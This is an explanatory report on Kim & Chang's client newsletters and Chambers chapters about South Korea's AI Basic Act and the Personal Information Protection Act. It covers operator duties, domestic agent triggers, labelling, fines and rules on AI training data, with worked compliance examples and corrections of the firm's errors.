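# Kim &amp; Chang's newsletters and client alerts on Korea's AI Basic Act

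## What does Kim &amp; Chang publish on the AI Basic Act, and what kind of law is it?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it, including foreign businesses whose conduct affects the Korean market. It also commits the state to supporting the industry. The binding text is in Korean, so a foreign company that wants to know how the law applies to it will often start with an English summary from a Korean law firm, the largest of which is Kim & Chang.

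### The firm and its channels

Kim & Chang was founded in 1973 and has its main office in Seoul, with others in Hong Kong, Singapore, Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. The firm's own Legal 500 profile, *Kim & Chang*, lists more than 2,100 professionals, including accountants, tax lawyers and patent attorneys. The Ministry of Justice counted 1,103 Korean-admitted lawyers at the firm on 25 February 2025, as The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported in *Large Law Firms Expanding Their Size*. The next largest firm, Kwangjang, had 599. The newspaper put Kim & Chang's 2024 revenue at an estimated 1.5 trillion won, more than three times that of any rival.

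A client newsletter, or client alert, is a short, free summary of a legal change that a law firm sends to clients and potential clients. It is not legal advice, because the writers know nothing about the reader's product and a firm is responsible for its advice only once a client has hired it for a particular matter. Newsletters are also advertising, so readers learn that a rule has changed and might matter to them, but the firm charges to determine whether the rule applies to a given product.

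Kim & Chang publishes its newsletters in English and Korean on its website. Some of the English ones also appear on Chambers and Legal 500, two London publishers that rank law firms and carry articles by them. These copies can appear months after the events they cover, as with an alert about an e-commerce amendment of 14 February 2025 that went up on Legal 500 on 4 September. The firm's page in Legal 500's *Legal Developments* showed ten posts from November 2024 to September 2025, posted on only four days. None of the ten deals with the AI Basic Act, although the Assembly passed it during that period.

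Chambers also publishes an annual guide to data protection law, and Kim & Chang writes its South Korean chapter. Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2024) wrote it for *Data Protection & Privacy 2024*, before the Act existed, and Chung, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote it for *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The chapters are mainly about personal data, but those from 2025 on include a short passage on the Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim & Chang to Host Seminar on Subordinate Legislation* announced a seminar by the firm on the draft rules under the Act for 25 September 2025, and the newspaper's *AI and Information Security Regulations in Flux* announced another for 25 February 2026.

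The written publications, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Publication | Where | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | South Korea chapter, *Data Protection & Privacy 2024* | Chambers | Full chapter, older than the Act |
| 11 March 2025 | South Korea chapter, 2025 edition | Chambers | Full chapter, short passage on the Act |
| Probably late January or February 2026 | "Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry" | Firm's website | Full newsletter |
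| No date shown | The same newsletter | Chambers | Shortened copy |
| 10 March 2026 | South Korea chapter, 2026 edition | Chambers | Full chapter, short passage on the Act |
| 18 May 2026 | The same newsletter | Legal 500 | Shortened copy |

Outside Kim & Chang's own archive, no alert from the firm has come to light on the December 2024 vote, the September and November 2025 drafts of the Enforcement Decree (the presidential decree that fills in the Act's details), or the changes to the Decree that the government proposed in May 2026. Rival firms wrote to their clients about several of these, in one case four days after the vote. Kim & Chang very likely did too, and those alerts would be in its archive.

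### The newsletter of 2026

"Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry" is the firm's most direct treatment of the Act in English outside its own website. Seven lawyers sign it: Min Chul Park, Jung-Chull Lee, Seong-Hyeon Bang, Yu Seok Jung, Han Kyul Nam, Eun Do Lee and Hyokyung Kim. None of them wrote the 2024 or 2025 Chambers chapter. The law is called the "AI Basic Act" in the newsletter and the "AI Framework Act" in the 2025 and 2026 chapters. "Basic Act" and "Framework Act" are both translations of the Korean word *gibonbeop*.

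The newsletter opens with the "AI Regulatory Rationalization Roadmap", a plan for revising the rules on the AI industry that the government announced on 27 November 2025. The roadmap takes up well over a third of the shortened text, and its items range from guidelines on fair use of copyrighted training data to the rules that make data centres install artwork and elevators. The newsletter then turns to the Act, with a paragraph on the Enforcement Decree, two points on the transparency guideline, and a passage on the grace period, a year or more in which the government expects to investigate and fine only in exceptional cases. The lawyers close by telling businesses to keep following developments, and link to the full version on the firm's site.

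This shortened version of the newsletter is an update for readers who already know the law. It defines none of the law's categories and lists few of its duties. It mentions high-impact AI, the category with the heaviest obligations, only once, in the part on the roadmap. A manager new to the subject would not learn from the text whether the Act applied to their company.

Legal 500's *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* (2026) is dated 18 May 2026, but it was probably written in late January or February. It treats the Act as already in force, describes a government task force "beginning in February 2026" as a plan, and mentions no event later than January. An earlier post by the firm on Legal 500 makes a delay in posting more plausible. Its alert on trade policy under the second Trump administration went up on 27 January 2025 but still referred to the inauguration of 20 January in the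 future tense. The newsletter therefore probably doesn't cover the three months or so before its May date.

### From nineteen bills to a law in force

The Act started as 19 separate bills. Yulchon, another Seoul law firm, describes how they became law in *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Assembly's committee for science and communications merged the bills and unanimously approved the result on 26 November 2024. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December, during the political turmoil that followed the president's impeachment. According to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, Korea became the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a comprehensive law on AI. Promulgation, the official publication that completes a Korean statute, followed on 21 January 2025 under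 the number 20676, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

By then the Assembly had already amended it. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* dates the vote to 30 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* gives 31 December, which looks like a mistake, since the Seoul firm Shin & Kim also gives the 30th. The amendment merged nine bills and was promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. Among other things, it renamed the national AI committee, added a definition of training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. Some of it applied immediately, while the parts that needed further rules were to take effect on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the changes to the Decree that the government proposed on 21 May to supply those rules.

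Much of the Act supports the AI industry rather than regulating it. The English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows 17 articles on building up the industry, including support for start-ups, training data, AI clusters and data centres. Six articles, 31 to 36, set out the duties that a company's lawyers worry about, and two more deal with penalties and fines. When the Assembly passed the Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT put the new national bodies and the support for industry ahead of the provisions on trust in *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). Kim & Chang's lawyers point out in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) that the Act has no category of prohibited AI.

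### Act, Decree, notices and Guidelines

Korean legislation has several layers. The Act is at the top, and only the National Assembly can change it. The Enforcement Decree comes next. It is also binding, and it sets the thresholds and procedures that the Act leaves open. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, then issues public notices on points of detail. The Guidelines come last, and are five documents in which MSIT explains how to meet the duties. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) lists their subjects as transparency, safety, how to identify high-impact AI, the responsibilities of businesses that offer it, and impact assessment.

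The rule for very large models is split across several of these layers. The Act imposes safety duties on AI trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the Decree sets that amount. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that MSIT's draft set it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The guideline on safety explains what the duties mean in practice.

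The Guidelines are not law, but Kim & Chang's lawyers write in Chambers that Korean regulators' guidance serves in practice as the standard for enforcement. A change to a guideline can therefore matter to a company as much as a change to the Decree, and MSIT can change a guideline without the Assembly's approval.

MSIT planned to release a draft Decree by the end of June 2025 but missed that deadline, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A first draft, with 34 provisions, appeared on 8 September. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) records that drafts of two public notices and the five Guidelines followed on 17 September. The formal consultation on the Decree ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Two days after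 it closed, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that MSIT would keep the draft largely as it was. The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to hold back on fines for a time.

Kim & Chang's newsletter calls the November 2025 text the "initial draft" of the Decree, which is true only of the formal procedure, since the September draft came first. The firm's 2026 Chambers chapter, updated on 10 March, makes a more serious error by still describing the subordinate rules and guidelines as unfinished. The newsletter is right on this point, since the Decree took effect with the Act on 22 January and MSIT published the final Guidelines the same month.

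### Who has duties under the Act

Article 2 defines AI very broadly. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI is the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception and understanding language. That definition would cover a spam filter, so most cases depend on the narrower terms.

The duties fall on **AI business operators**, which are either developers or deployers. An **AI developer** develops AI and provides it to others. Shin & Kim's examples are OpenAI, with ChatGPT, and the Korean internet company Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model. An **AI deployer** offers a product or service that uses a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's example is Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company whose writing service uses AI models.

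A **User** receives the product or service and has none of the operators' duties. Someone who makes a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and publishes it is a User, even if the video is part of their business. The Korean words for deployer (*iyong-saeopja*, roughly "using business") and user (*iyongja*) are easy to confuse because they share a root. This helps explain why Kim & Chang's lawyers list, among the main revisions to the transparency guideline, a clear statement that the transparency duty applies to deployers and not to users.

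The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation* reports that, just before the Act took effect, the government addressed whether someone who builds an image generator at home is an operator. The government's answer depends on the person's purpose. Someone who makes images as a hobby, or just once, is not an operator. The Act is aimed at those who provide products and services, so continuing use of the tool counts towards operator status.

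### High-impact, generative and high-performance AI

Whether the Act's main duties apply to an operator depends on the kind of AI involved. The Act singles out AI that is high-impact, generative or high-performance.

**High-impact AI** is AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in a field on a statutory list. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, hiring and credit assessment, according to Kim & Chang's 2026 chapter. A system that scores applicants for a bank loan is an example. Music is not on the list, so a song recommendation system falls outside the definition however many people use it.

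**Generative AI** produces text, sound, images or other output modelled on its input data. An image generator is the clearest example. The label applies regardless of the field of use, so it covers both a toy for making birthday cards and a tool for a newsroom.

Whether a system counts as **high-performance AI** depends on how much computation was used to train it. A general-purpose language model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed MSIT's threshold, while one trained with a tenth of that would not, even if a hospital relied on it every day. The hospital's system could still count as high-impact AI because it is used in healthcare, and as generative AI because it writes text. If a product falls into more than one category, its operator has to meet the duties for each.

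## What does the firm tell businesses they must do under the Act and its Enforcement Decree?

The copies of Kim & Chang's newsletter posted on Chambers and Legal 500 explain only three of the Act's rules in detail: the labelling of AI output, the domestic agent and the grace period. The firm's 2025 Chambers chapter summarises the duties for high-performance AI, but without the figures, because the Decree did not yet exist. Readers have to go to the Act, the Decree and the Guidelines for the rest.

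*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) is one of the fullest accounts of these requirements in English. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, translates the Act's main articles and cites the Decree and Guidelines item by item. Park is also a member of the presidential AI council and has campaigned to amend the Act, so the paper's criticisms come from a participant in the debate. Its account of what the rules require largely matches the one in Shin & Kim's client newsletters.

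### Notice and labels for generative AI

Article 31 contains three duties. An operator whose product runs on generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. An operator that provides generative AI must also label the output as AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing (a deepfake), the operator must make its AI origin easy for users to recognise.

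The Decree lets the operator put the advance notice in the contract, the terms of use, the manual, the packaging or the service screen. For ordinary output, the operator can choose a label that people can perceive, such as a logo, or one that only machines can read, such as metadata. An operator that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once in text or speech. Deepfakes need a label that people can perceive.

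Kim & Chang's lawyers correctly describe the change in the final guideline that matters most for product design. In the copy on Chambers, they explain that the guideline allows "more flexible labeling" for output that stays inside a service than for output that users download or share. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters, and The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled* describe the same distinction.

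Kim & Chang don't explain what either kind of label looks like, but Shin & Kim give examples from the guideline in their newsletter on the content industry. Inside a service, a chatbot can display a logo in the chat window or a notice at the start of the conversation. A game can use a character's name to show that the character is AI. A tool for drafting documents needs a logo on the interface and a notice before use, but no label on each document.

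If users can download or share the output, the operator has to mark the file itself, even if the interface already discloses the use of AI. An ordinary image can carry a visible logo or an invisible watermark. A deepfake video needs a visible mark throughout, unless it is an artistic or creative work, in which case the operator can place the notice where it won't interfere with viewing.

The shortened newsletter leaves out exceptions to the notice and labelling duties. According to Shin & Kim, some or all of these duties do not apply if the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name, or if the operator uses the AI only for its own internal work.

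Park doubts that these rules will do much good. Someone who asks an image generator for a picture already knows that AI made it, and anyone who wants to deceive others can crop out a logo. End users, to whom the Act does not apply, make most deepfakes. Park also questions whether the kind of general disclosure the Decree allows satisfies the Act's requirement to notify users in advance. A cautious company would therefore show the notice on screen before first use rather than rely on its terms and conditions.

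### Does the transparency duty fall only on deployers?

The newsletter is right that Users have no transparency duty. But it says the duty applies strictly to "AI deployers", while all three duties in Article 31 of the Act fall on AI business operators, which include developers.

The guideline is closer to the firm's wording. According to Park's analysis, MSIT's rules make deployers responsible for both the notice and the labels. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* similarly reports that the duty falls on the business that directly provides the AI product or service, including a business overseas. But MSIT also counts a developer that sells its own product to customers as a deployer, so a company that builds an image generator and offers it to the public has to comply.

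The position of a developer that supplies only other AI businesses is less clear. Shin & Kim give the example of software that makes film actors look younger, where one company develops the technology, a second uses it to offer a service to film-makers, and a studio buys the service. They say the transparency duty applies to both the developer and the service provider, and they treat the studio as a User. On Park's reading, the developer would have no such duty. The newsletter's sentence is not a reliable exemption for developers because, as Park points out, the guideline does not bind the courts.

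The word "deployer" can also mislead readers who know European law. In the EU's AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. MSIT treats that employer as a User. These readers could conclude from the newsletter that the employer has to give the notice, when the duty falls on the company that sold the tool. Cooley, an American law firm, warns that the Korean categories do not correspond to the European ones.

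The newsletter also describes all five Guidelines as covering the obligations of "AI deployers", but one of them covers safety duties that, according to Park, MSIT assigns to developers. Kim & Chang's lawyers probably use "AI deployer" loosely to mean any AI business operator.

### High-impact AI: status and duties

Under Article 33, an operator must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it, and can ask MSIT to confirm its conclusion. The Asia Business Daily reported that, under the November 2025 draft of the Decree, the government would weigh the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential harm to basic rights, and reply within 30 days.

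The Act's list of fields makes high-impact AI look like a larger category than MSIT's guideline does. Hiring is on the list, but Park reports that the final guideline covers only fully automated hiring. For loans, it covers certain kinds of review that AI significantly affects. MSIT has said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, though the guideline also lists railway systems, school examinations and the riskiest class of medical devices. A company that relied only on the fields listed in Kim & Chang's 2026 chapter could easily conclude that it had high-impact AI when MSIT would disagree.

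An operator that does have high-impact AI must take five measures under Article 34. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes what the September 2025 drafts expected of each:

- **Risk management:** a written plan for finding, assessing and reducing risks, from design until the operator retires the system.
- **Explanation:** a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically feasible.
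- **User protection:** lawful data collection and testing during development, then monitoring, a channel for feedback and remedies for harm once the system is in use.
- **Human oversight:** rules on when and how people can step in, a means of stopping the system, and training for the staff responsible.
- **Records:** documents that show the operator has taken these measures.

Shin & Kim says the operator must keep the records for five years. It must also post the main points of the risk and explanation plans, the user protection measures, and the name and contact details of the people overseeing the system. It can post these on its website or at its premises, and can leave out trade secrets.

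Developers and deployers share some of this work. Under the guideline, the developer should document how the system reaches its results and what data it was trained on, while the deployer should write and carry out the explanation plan. In the drafts that Baker Botts summarised, a business could rely on measures the developer had already taken, provided it did not substantially change what the system does. The Decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear plants, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the measures if they comply with their own sector's laws.

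Article 35 adds an assessment of the AI's impact on basic rights, but operators need only "endeavor" to carry it out, and MSIT cannot order them to do so or fine them if they don't. Operators do have a commercial incentive, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

These protections are for Users, who are often not the people the AI judges. If a developer sells a hiring system to an employer, the Act entitles the employer to advance notice and a protection plan, but the job applicant gets neither directly. Park considers this the Act's central mistake and compares it to an environmental law that protected only a polluting factory's customers. The guideline on operators' responsibilities recommends considering affected people, but Park finds no basis for that in the Act's text.

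### High-performance AI: the missing figure

In the 2025 Chambers chapter, Chung and colleagues write that the safety duties apply once training computation passes "a certain threshold". Their summary of the duties matches Article 32. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to MSIT.

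The final Decree kept the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations and added two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be ones that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Digital Today confirms that a system must meet all three conditions. Baker Botts had read the September 2025 drafts as covering systems that were either above the threshold or otherwise designated as frontier or high-risk.

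Under the same drafts, an operator would file its first results within three months of confirming that its system was covered, and then report every year. It would also report within one month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident.

This duty mainly concerns a few large American developers. When Park wrote in 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold, while the research group Epoch AI estimated the training computation of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. Park thinks the threshold needs rethinking because a model's abilities now depend heavily on the computation it uses when answering, as well as on its training.

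### Which foreign companies need a domestic agent?

The newsletter's most serious error concerns which operators must appoint a domestic agent. Kim & Chang's lawyers write that the final Decree "clarifies the category" of these operators, and they define it as AI deployers that MSIT has already fined for disobeying its suspension or corrective orders. Under that definition, a foreign company that had never been fined for this would not need an agent.

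Article 29(1) of the Decree in fact has four triggers. A foreign operator with no address or place of business in Korea needs an agent if any one of these is true:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- it had an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
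- MSIT has fined it for disobeying a suspension or corrective order.

Park cites the article's four items and writes that meeting any one is enough. The Korean text of Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) joins the size thresholds and the earlier fine with *ttoneun* ("or"). The International Trade Administration likewise presents the fine as an additional ground. Two other English summaries, Cooley's and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, list the three size thresholds but leave out the fine.

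Most likely, the final Decree reworded the fourth trigger, and the newsletter, or a shortened version of it, presented the new wording as the whole rule. MSIT expects to impose hardly any fines during the grace period, so a reader who trusted the sentence would conclude that almost no foreign company needs an agent yet. But the size thresholds have applied since 22 January 2026.

The agent submits safety reports for high-performance AI, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the operator's measures for high-impact AI. A company that fails to appoint a required agent can be fined up to 30 million won.

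### The grace period and the fines

The newsletter is mostly accurate on the grace period. It gives fatal accidents and human rights violations as examples of the exceptional cases in which MSIT would still investigate and fine operators, which agrees with Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration. Since the grace period lasts at least a year, it cannot end before 22 January 2027.

Kim & Chang's lawyers overstate the delay when they describe a period in which "enforcement of the AI Basic Act would be suspended". MSIT has put off its investigations and fines, but the duties have applied since January 2026. A company that ignores them will have no notices, labels or records in place if a serious incident leads to an investigation.

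The shortened newsletter does not give the maximum fine, which is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. According to Cooley, a business can be fined for failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint an agent, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. If a label is missing, Shin & Kim says MSIT first orders the operator to correct it, so a fine follows only if the operator disobeys. Failing to take the high-impact measures also leads to an order first.

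A fine of this size is trivial for a large company. The greater threat is an order to suspend the service, which Cooley says MSIT can issue if the service endangers safety.

### The Regulatory Rationalization Roadmap

The Roadmap takes up much of the newsletter but places no duties on anyone. The government divided it into technology development, the use of AI services, infrastructure, and reliability and security. Under technology development, it promised guidance on patents and designs for AI-generated work, easier use of synthetic and pseudonymised data, and wider access to public data. Under the use of AI services, it planned to let developers of self-driving cars use original video footage and to relax the rules for outdoor robots. Under reliability and security, it committed to writing the detailed rules under the AI Basic Act, including the criteria for high-impact AI. Much of that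 work was complete by the time the newsletter appeared.

### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian company with no office in Korea sells two products there. One is an image generator for the public, built on the company's own model, which took 10²⁴ operations to train. The other, sold to Korean employers, reads résumés and rejects weak applicants without a recruiter looking at them. Last year the company had total revenue of 300 billion won, including 12 billion won from AI services in Korea. It averaged 200,000 daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year, and MSIT has never fined it.

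The company needs a domestic agent because its AI revenue is above 10 billion won. Its total revenue and user numbers are well below the thresholds, but any one trigger is enough. A manager who had read only the newsletter would miss this requirement, because they would check only whether MSIT had ever fined the company, and it had not.

The duties for generative AI apply to the image generator. The company must tell users in advance that the product uses AI. While a picture stays in the app, a logo on the interface is enough. When a user downloads it, the file itself must carry a mark, which must be visible if the picture could pass for a real photograph. The safety duties don't apply because the model used only a hundredth of the threshold computation.

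The résumé tool is in a listed field and decides without human involvement, so it is very likely high-impact. The company has to notify the employers that buy it, take the five measures, post the main points and keep records for five years. If the tool only ranked applicants and a recruiter made each decision, it would probably fall outside the category under MSIT's guideline, but the company would still have to carry out the check.

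| Rule | Does it apply to the company? | Coverage in the shortened newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic agent | Yes, because of AI revenue | Only the trigger based on an earlier fine |
| Advance notice | Yes, for both products | A general reference to transparency |
| Labels on images | Yes | The distinction between in-service and exported output, without the methods |
| Check for high-impact status | Yes | None |
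| Five high-impact measures | Yes, if the tool rejects applicants by itself | None |
| Safety duties for high-performance AI | No | None |
| Grace period | Yes, until at least 22 January 2027 | Covered, with the exceptions |
| Maximum fine of 30 million won | Yes | No amount |

The failure to appoint an agent is the easiest of these failures for MSIT to prove once the grace period ends. MSIT would need to show only the company's revenue and that no agent was appointed, whereas a dispute over the résumé tool could depend on how much a recruiter does in practice.

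## What does the firm say about personal data used in AI?

In the 2025 Chambers chapter, Chung, Han and colleagues write that the AI Basic Act "relies on the existing PIPA regulations" for personal information, meaning those under the older Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). An AI business in Korea therefore answers to two regulators, MSIT and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which enforces PIPA.

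### What each regulator controls

If a company offers a chatbot to the Korean public, MSIT can ask whether it told users that the product runs on AI and whether it labels the output. Even if the company's notice satisfies MSIT, the PIPC can still ask on what legal basis the company collects users' conversations, whether it trains its models on them, and whether it sends them abroad.

The AI Basic Act protects Users, while PIPA gives rights to anyone whose data a business handles. Chung, Han and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who is disqualified by an AI analysis of an interview or application form. PIPA may entitle that applicant to an explanation, or to refuse the decision. These rights fill part of the gap that Park criticises in the AI Basic Act.

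Foreign companies have to deal with both regulators. Unlike the AI Basic Act, PIPA has no express provision on conduct abroad. The 2026 chapter explains that, to decide whether PIPA applies, the PIPC considers whether a business offers goods or services to people in Korea, affects them, or has an establishment there. According to the 2024 chapter, the PIPC fined AI service providers with no presence in Korea over leaks of personal information in the second half of 2023. In November 2025, it referred the foreign operator of an online wiki to law enforcement for refusing to hand over documents.

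### Training a model on personal data

PIPA requires a separate legal basis for each thing a business does with personal data, such as collecting it, giving it to another company or sending it abroad. The main bases are consent, a specific law, a contract with the person, and the business's legitimate interests. Korean companies have mostly relied on consent. According to the 2024 chapter, legitimate interests must "clearly" prevail over the person's rights, so this basis is "rarely recognised".

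That view is now too pessimistic for AI training. On 6 August 2025 the PIPC published guidelines on personal data in generative AI. Shin & Kim report that the guidelines give legitimate interests as the basis for training on publicly available personal data. Developers need a basis other than consent because they cannot ask everyone named on the millions of web pages they collect. The Asia Business Daily reported that the PIPC still warned that indiscriminate scraping could infringe people's rights.

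The same guidelines let a company improve its AI service with data it collected under consent, a contract or legitimate interests. Before training, it should delete or disguise resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and card numbers. It should also protect the finished model against attacks designed to extract personal data. To use customers' data for an unrelated purpose, the company normally needs new consent or another legal basis.

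PIPA lets a company use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public-interest records. Pseudonymising data means removing or replacing details so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. The 2024 chapter reports that a court had ordered a mobile carrier to stop pseudonymising its customers' data when they objected. The Supreme Court ruled the other way on 18 July 2025, so the chapter now gives the opposite of the current rule. Lee & Ko, a Seoul firm that represented the defendant, writes in the 2026 Chambers guide that the ruling supports using pseudonymised data in AI training.

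### Guidelines, sandbox and inspections

By March 2025 the PIPC had published six guidelines relevant to AI. According to Chung, Han and colleagues, they cover publicly disclosed information, unstructured data, biometric information, synthetic data, mobile image devices and transparency. The 2025 chapter also describes the PIPC's AI Privacy Risk Management Model, a guide to identifying, measuring and reducing the privacy risks of different AI models and uses.

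A company that is unsure about a planned product can ask for a preliminary adequacy review to work out with the PIPC how the product can comply. The regulatory sandbox goes further and lets a company release and test a product without following some or all of the data rules. The chapters don't give examples or time limits for the sandbox, but PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) mentions tools against voice phishing and self-driving robots, both of which needed real voice or video data, and says approvals last two to four years.

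The PIPC also inspected AI services in 2023 and 2024. According to the 2025 chapter, the commission recommended stronger protection for personal data in training sets and told providers to notify users clearly that their input was being reviewed. The chapter doesn't name the companies and mentions no fines.

The PIPC's newer guidance calls for much more detail. On 24 April 2026 it revised its guidelines for writing privacy policies and added an appendix on generative AI, which The Asia Business Daily's *Privacy Policies to Become Simpler and More Specific in Response to AI* summarises. A provider should say whether it trains on what users enter, how they can opt out, and how they can report or challenge an inappropriate response. Its policy should also list any prompts or outputs it stores and warn users about entering sensitive information. The chatbot company therefore needs a notice about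 AI to satisfy MSIT and a separate explanation of training in its privacy policy.

### The training provision that starts in March 2027

Sandbox approvals expire, and the PIPC wanted a permanent rule in PIPA. The National Assembly passed one on 20 August 2026, five months after Kim & Chang updated its latest Chambers chapter. Jang (장, 2026) reports in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* that the amendment became Act No. 21910 on 8 September and takes effect on 9 March 2027. It will let a business develop or improve AI using personal data it lawfully collected for another purpose, in its original form and without new consent.

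Bae, Kim & Lee's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) sets out the conditions, all of which a business must meet before the PIPC can approve the use:

- anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI difficult to develop;
- the business has the safeguards that the decree under PIPA will specify;
- the project serves the public interest, a social benefit or the interests of the people concerned or third parties, and the risk of unjustified harm is clearly low.

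The PIPC's English release joins the need for original data and the public interest with "or", which suggests that either is enough. The release is an unofficial translation, so Bae, Kim & Lee's account, which cites the amendment article by article, is safer to rely on.

When the PIPC approves an application, it must publish the applicant's name and the main points it reviewed. Some projects, especially those involving sensitive data, will need a risk assessment first. A business that doesn't start within six months without good reason can lose the right to use the data. On 23 November 2026 the PIPC proposed detailed rules. Segye Ilbo (2026), in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*, reported that these would also require a business to name a person responsible and destroy the data once it no longer needs them.

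The provision doesn't cover new data collection or transfers to third parties, so developers can't rely on it to scrape new data or obtain another company's customer records. It also gives the PIPC wide discretion over which projects go ahead. The title of privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min's analysis of the bill, *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, points to that concern.

### How the three chapters differ

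| Subject | 2024 chapter | 2025 chapter | 2026 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Only a bill | Passed, not yet in force | In force, but with the detailed rules wrongly described as unfinished |
| Automated decisions | Rights due to start on 15 March 2024 | Rights in force, with the hiring example | Rights in force, without the example |
| PIPC guidance on AI | Planned | Six guidelines and a description of the risk model | A longer list of topics, including generative AI |
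| PIPC action on AI services | Fines for leaks in 2023 | Inspections in 2023 and 2024 | None mentioned |
| Sandbox and preliminary review | Not covered | Both described | Both described |
| Maximum PIPA penalty | No percentage | 3% of revenue | 3% of revenue |

The 2026 chapter is the firm's most recent full account, but it is less informative on AI than the 2025 chapter. It mentions the August 2025 guidelines only as "generative AI" in a list of topics, so a developer would learn that guidance existed but not that it covered scraping or training on users' data. The risk management model is now just another item in that list. A reader who wants the firm's view of AI and personal data also needs the 2025 chapter, and needs other sources for the guidelines themselves.

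The 2026 chapter adds a useful change on transfers abroad. Earlier in 2025, the PIPC had not recognised any country's data protection as equivalent to Korea's, but in September it recognised the EU's. This gives a company that trains models on servers in the EU a basis for sending Korean data there without separate consent to the transfer.

### Penalties since September 2026

The chapter's figure of 3% was correct when Kim & Chang updated it on 10 March 2026, but the Assembly had voted almost a month earlier to allow penalties of up to 10%. The change is missing from Kim & Chang's part of the Chambers guide, though Lee & Ko explains it elsewhere in the guide. Yulchon's *Amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act, Its Enforcement Decree* (2026) dates the amendment's promulgation to 10 March, the same day as the update. The amendment took effect on 11 September 2026.

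The ordinary maximum is still 3% of total revenue, excluding revenue unrelated to the violation. The PIPC can go up to 10% if:

- a business commits the same type of violation again within three years of a penalty, each time intentionally or through gross negligence;
- a violation that is intentional or grossly negligent affects more than ten million people;
- a data breach results from the business's failure to obey a corrective order.

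The Canadian company described earlier could owe 9 billion won for an ordinary PIPA violation and 30 billion won for an aggravated one if all of its 300 billion won revenue counted. Under the AI Basic Act, it could owe at most 30 million won. MSIT's grace period also doesn't cover PIPA, so a company that prioritizes compliance work by the size and timing of penalties would start with personal data.

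The PIPC imposes very large penalties. *AmCham holds seminar on Korea's revised privacy law* (Jung, 2026) reports one of 624.6 billion won against an e-commerce platform, which the PIPC names as Coupang. That case concerned data breaches rather than AI, but an AI company that leaked training data or stored conversations could face the same kind of penalty.

The revised law also makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for data protection and requires businesses to warn people about certain possible breaches before confirming them. From 1 July 2027, businesses above a size that the decree will set must obtain a security and privacy certificate.

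### A refused loan

Suppose a Korean lender takes loan applications through an app. The lender's own model rejects an applicant within seconds based on her income, debts and repayment record, and no employee looks at the application.

PIPA's rules on automated decisions apply because the system is fully automated. The lender must already have disclosed its criteria and procedures, and how it processes personal data, in a form people can easily understand. The applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision. The applicant would not have these particular rights if an employee had reviewed the application and made the decision.

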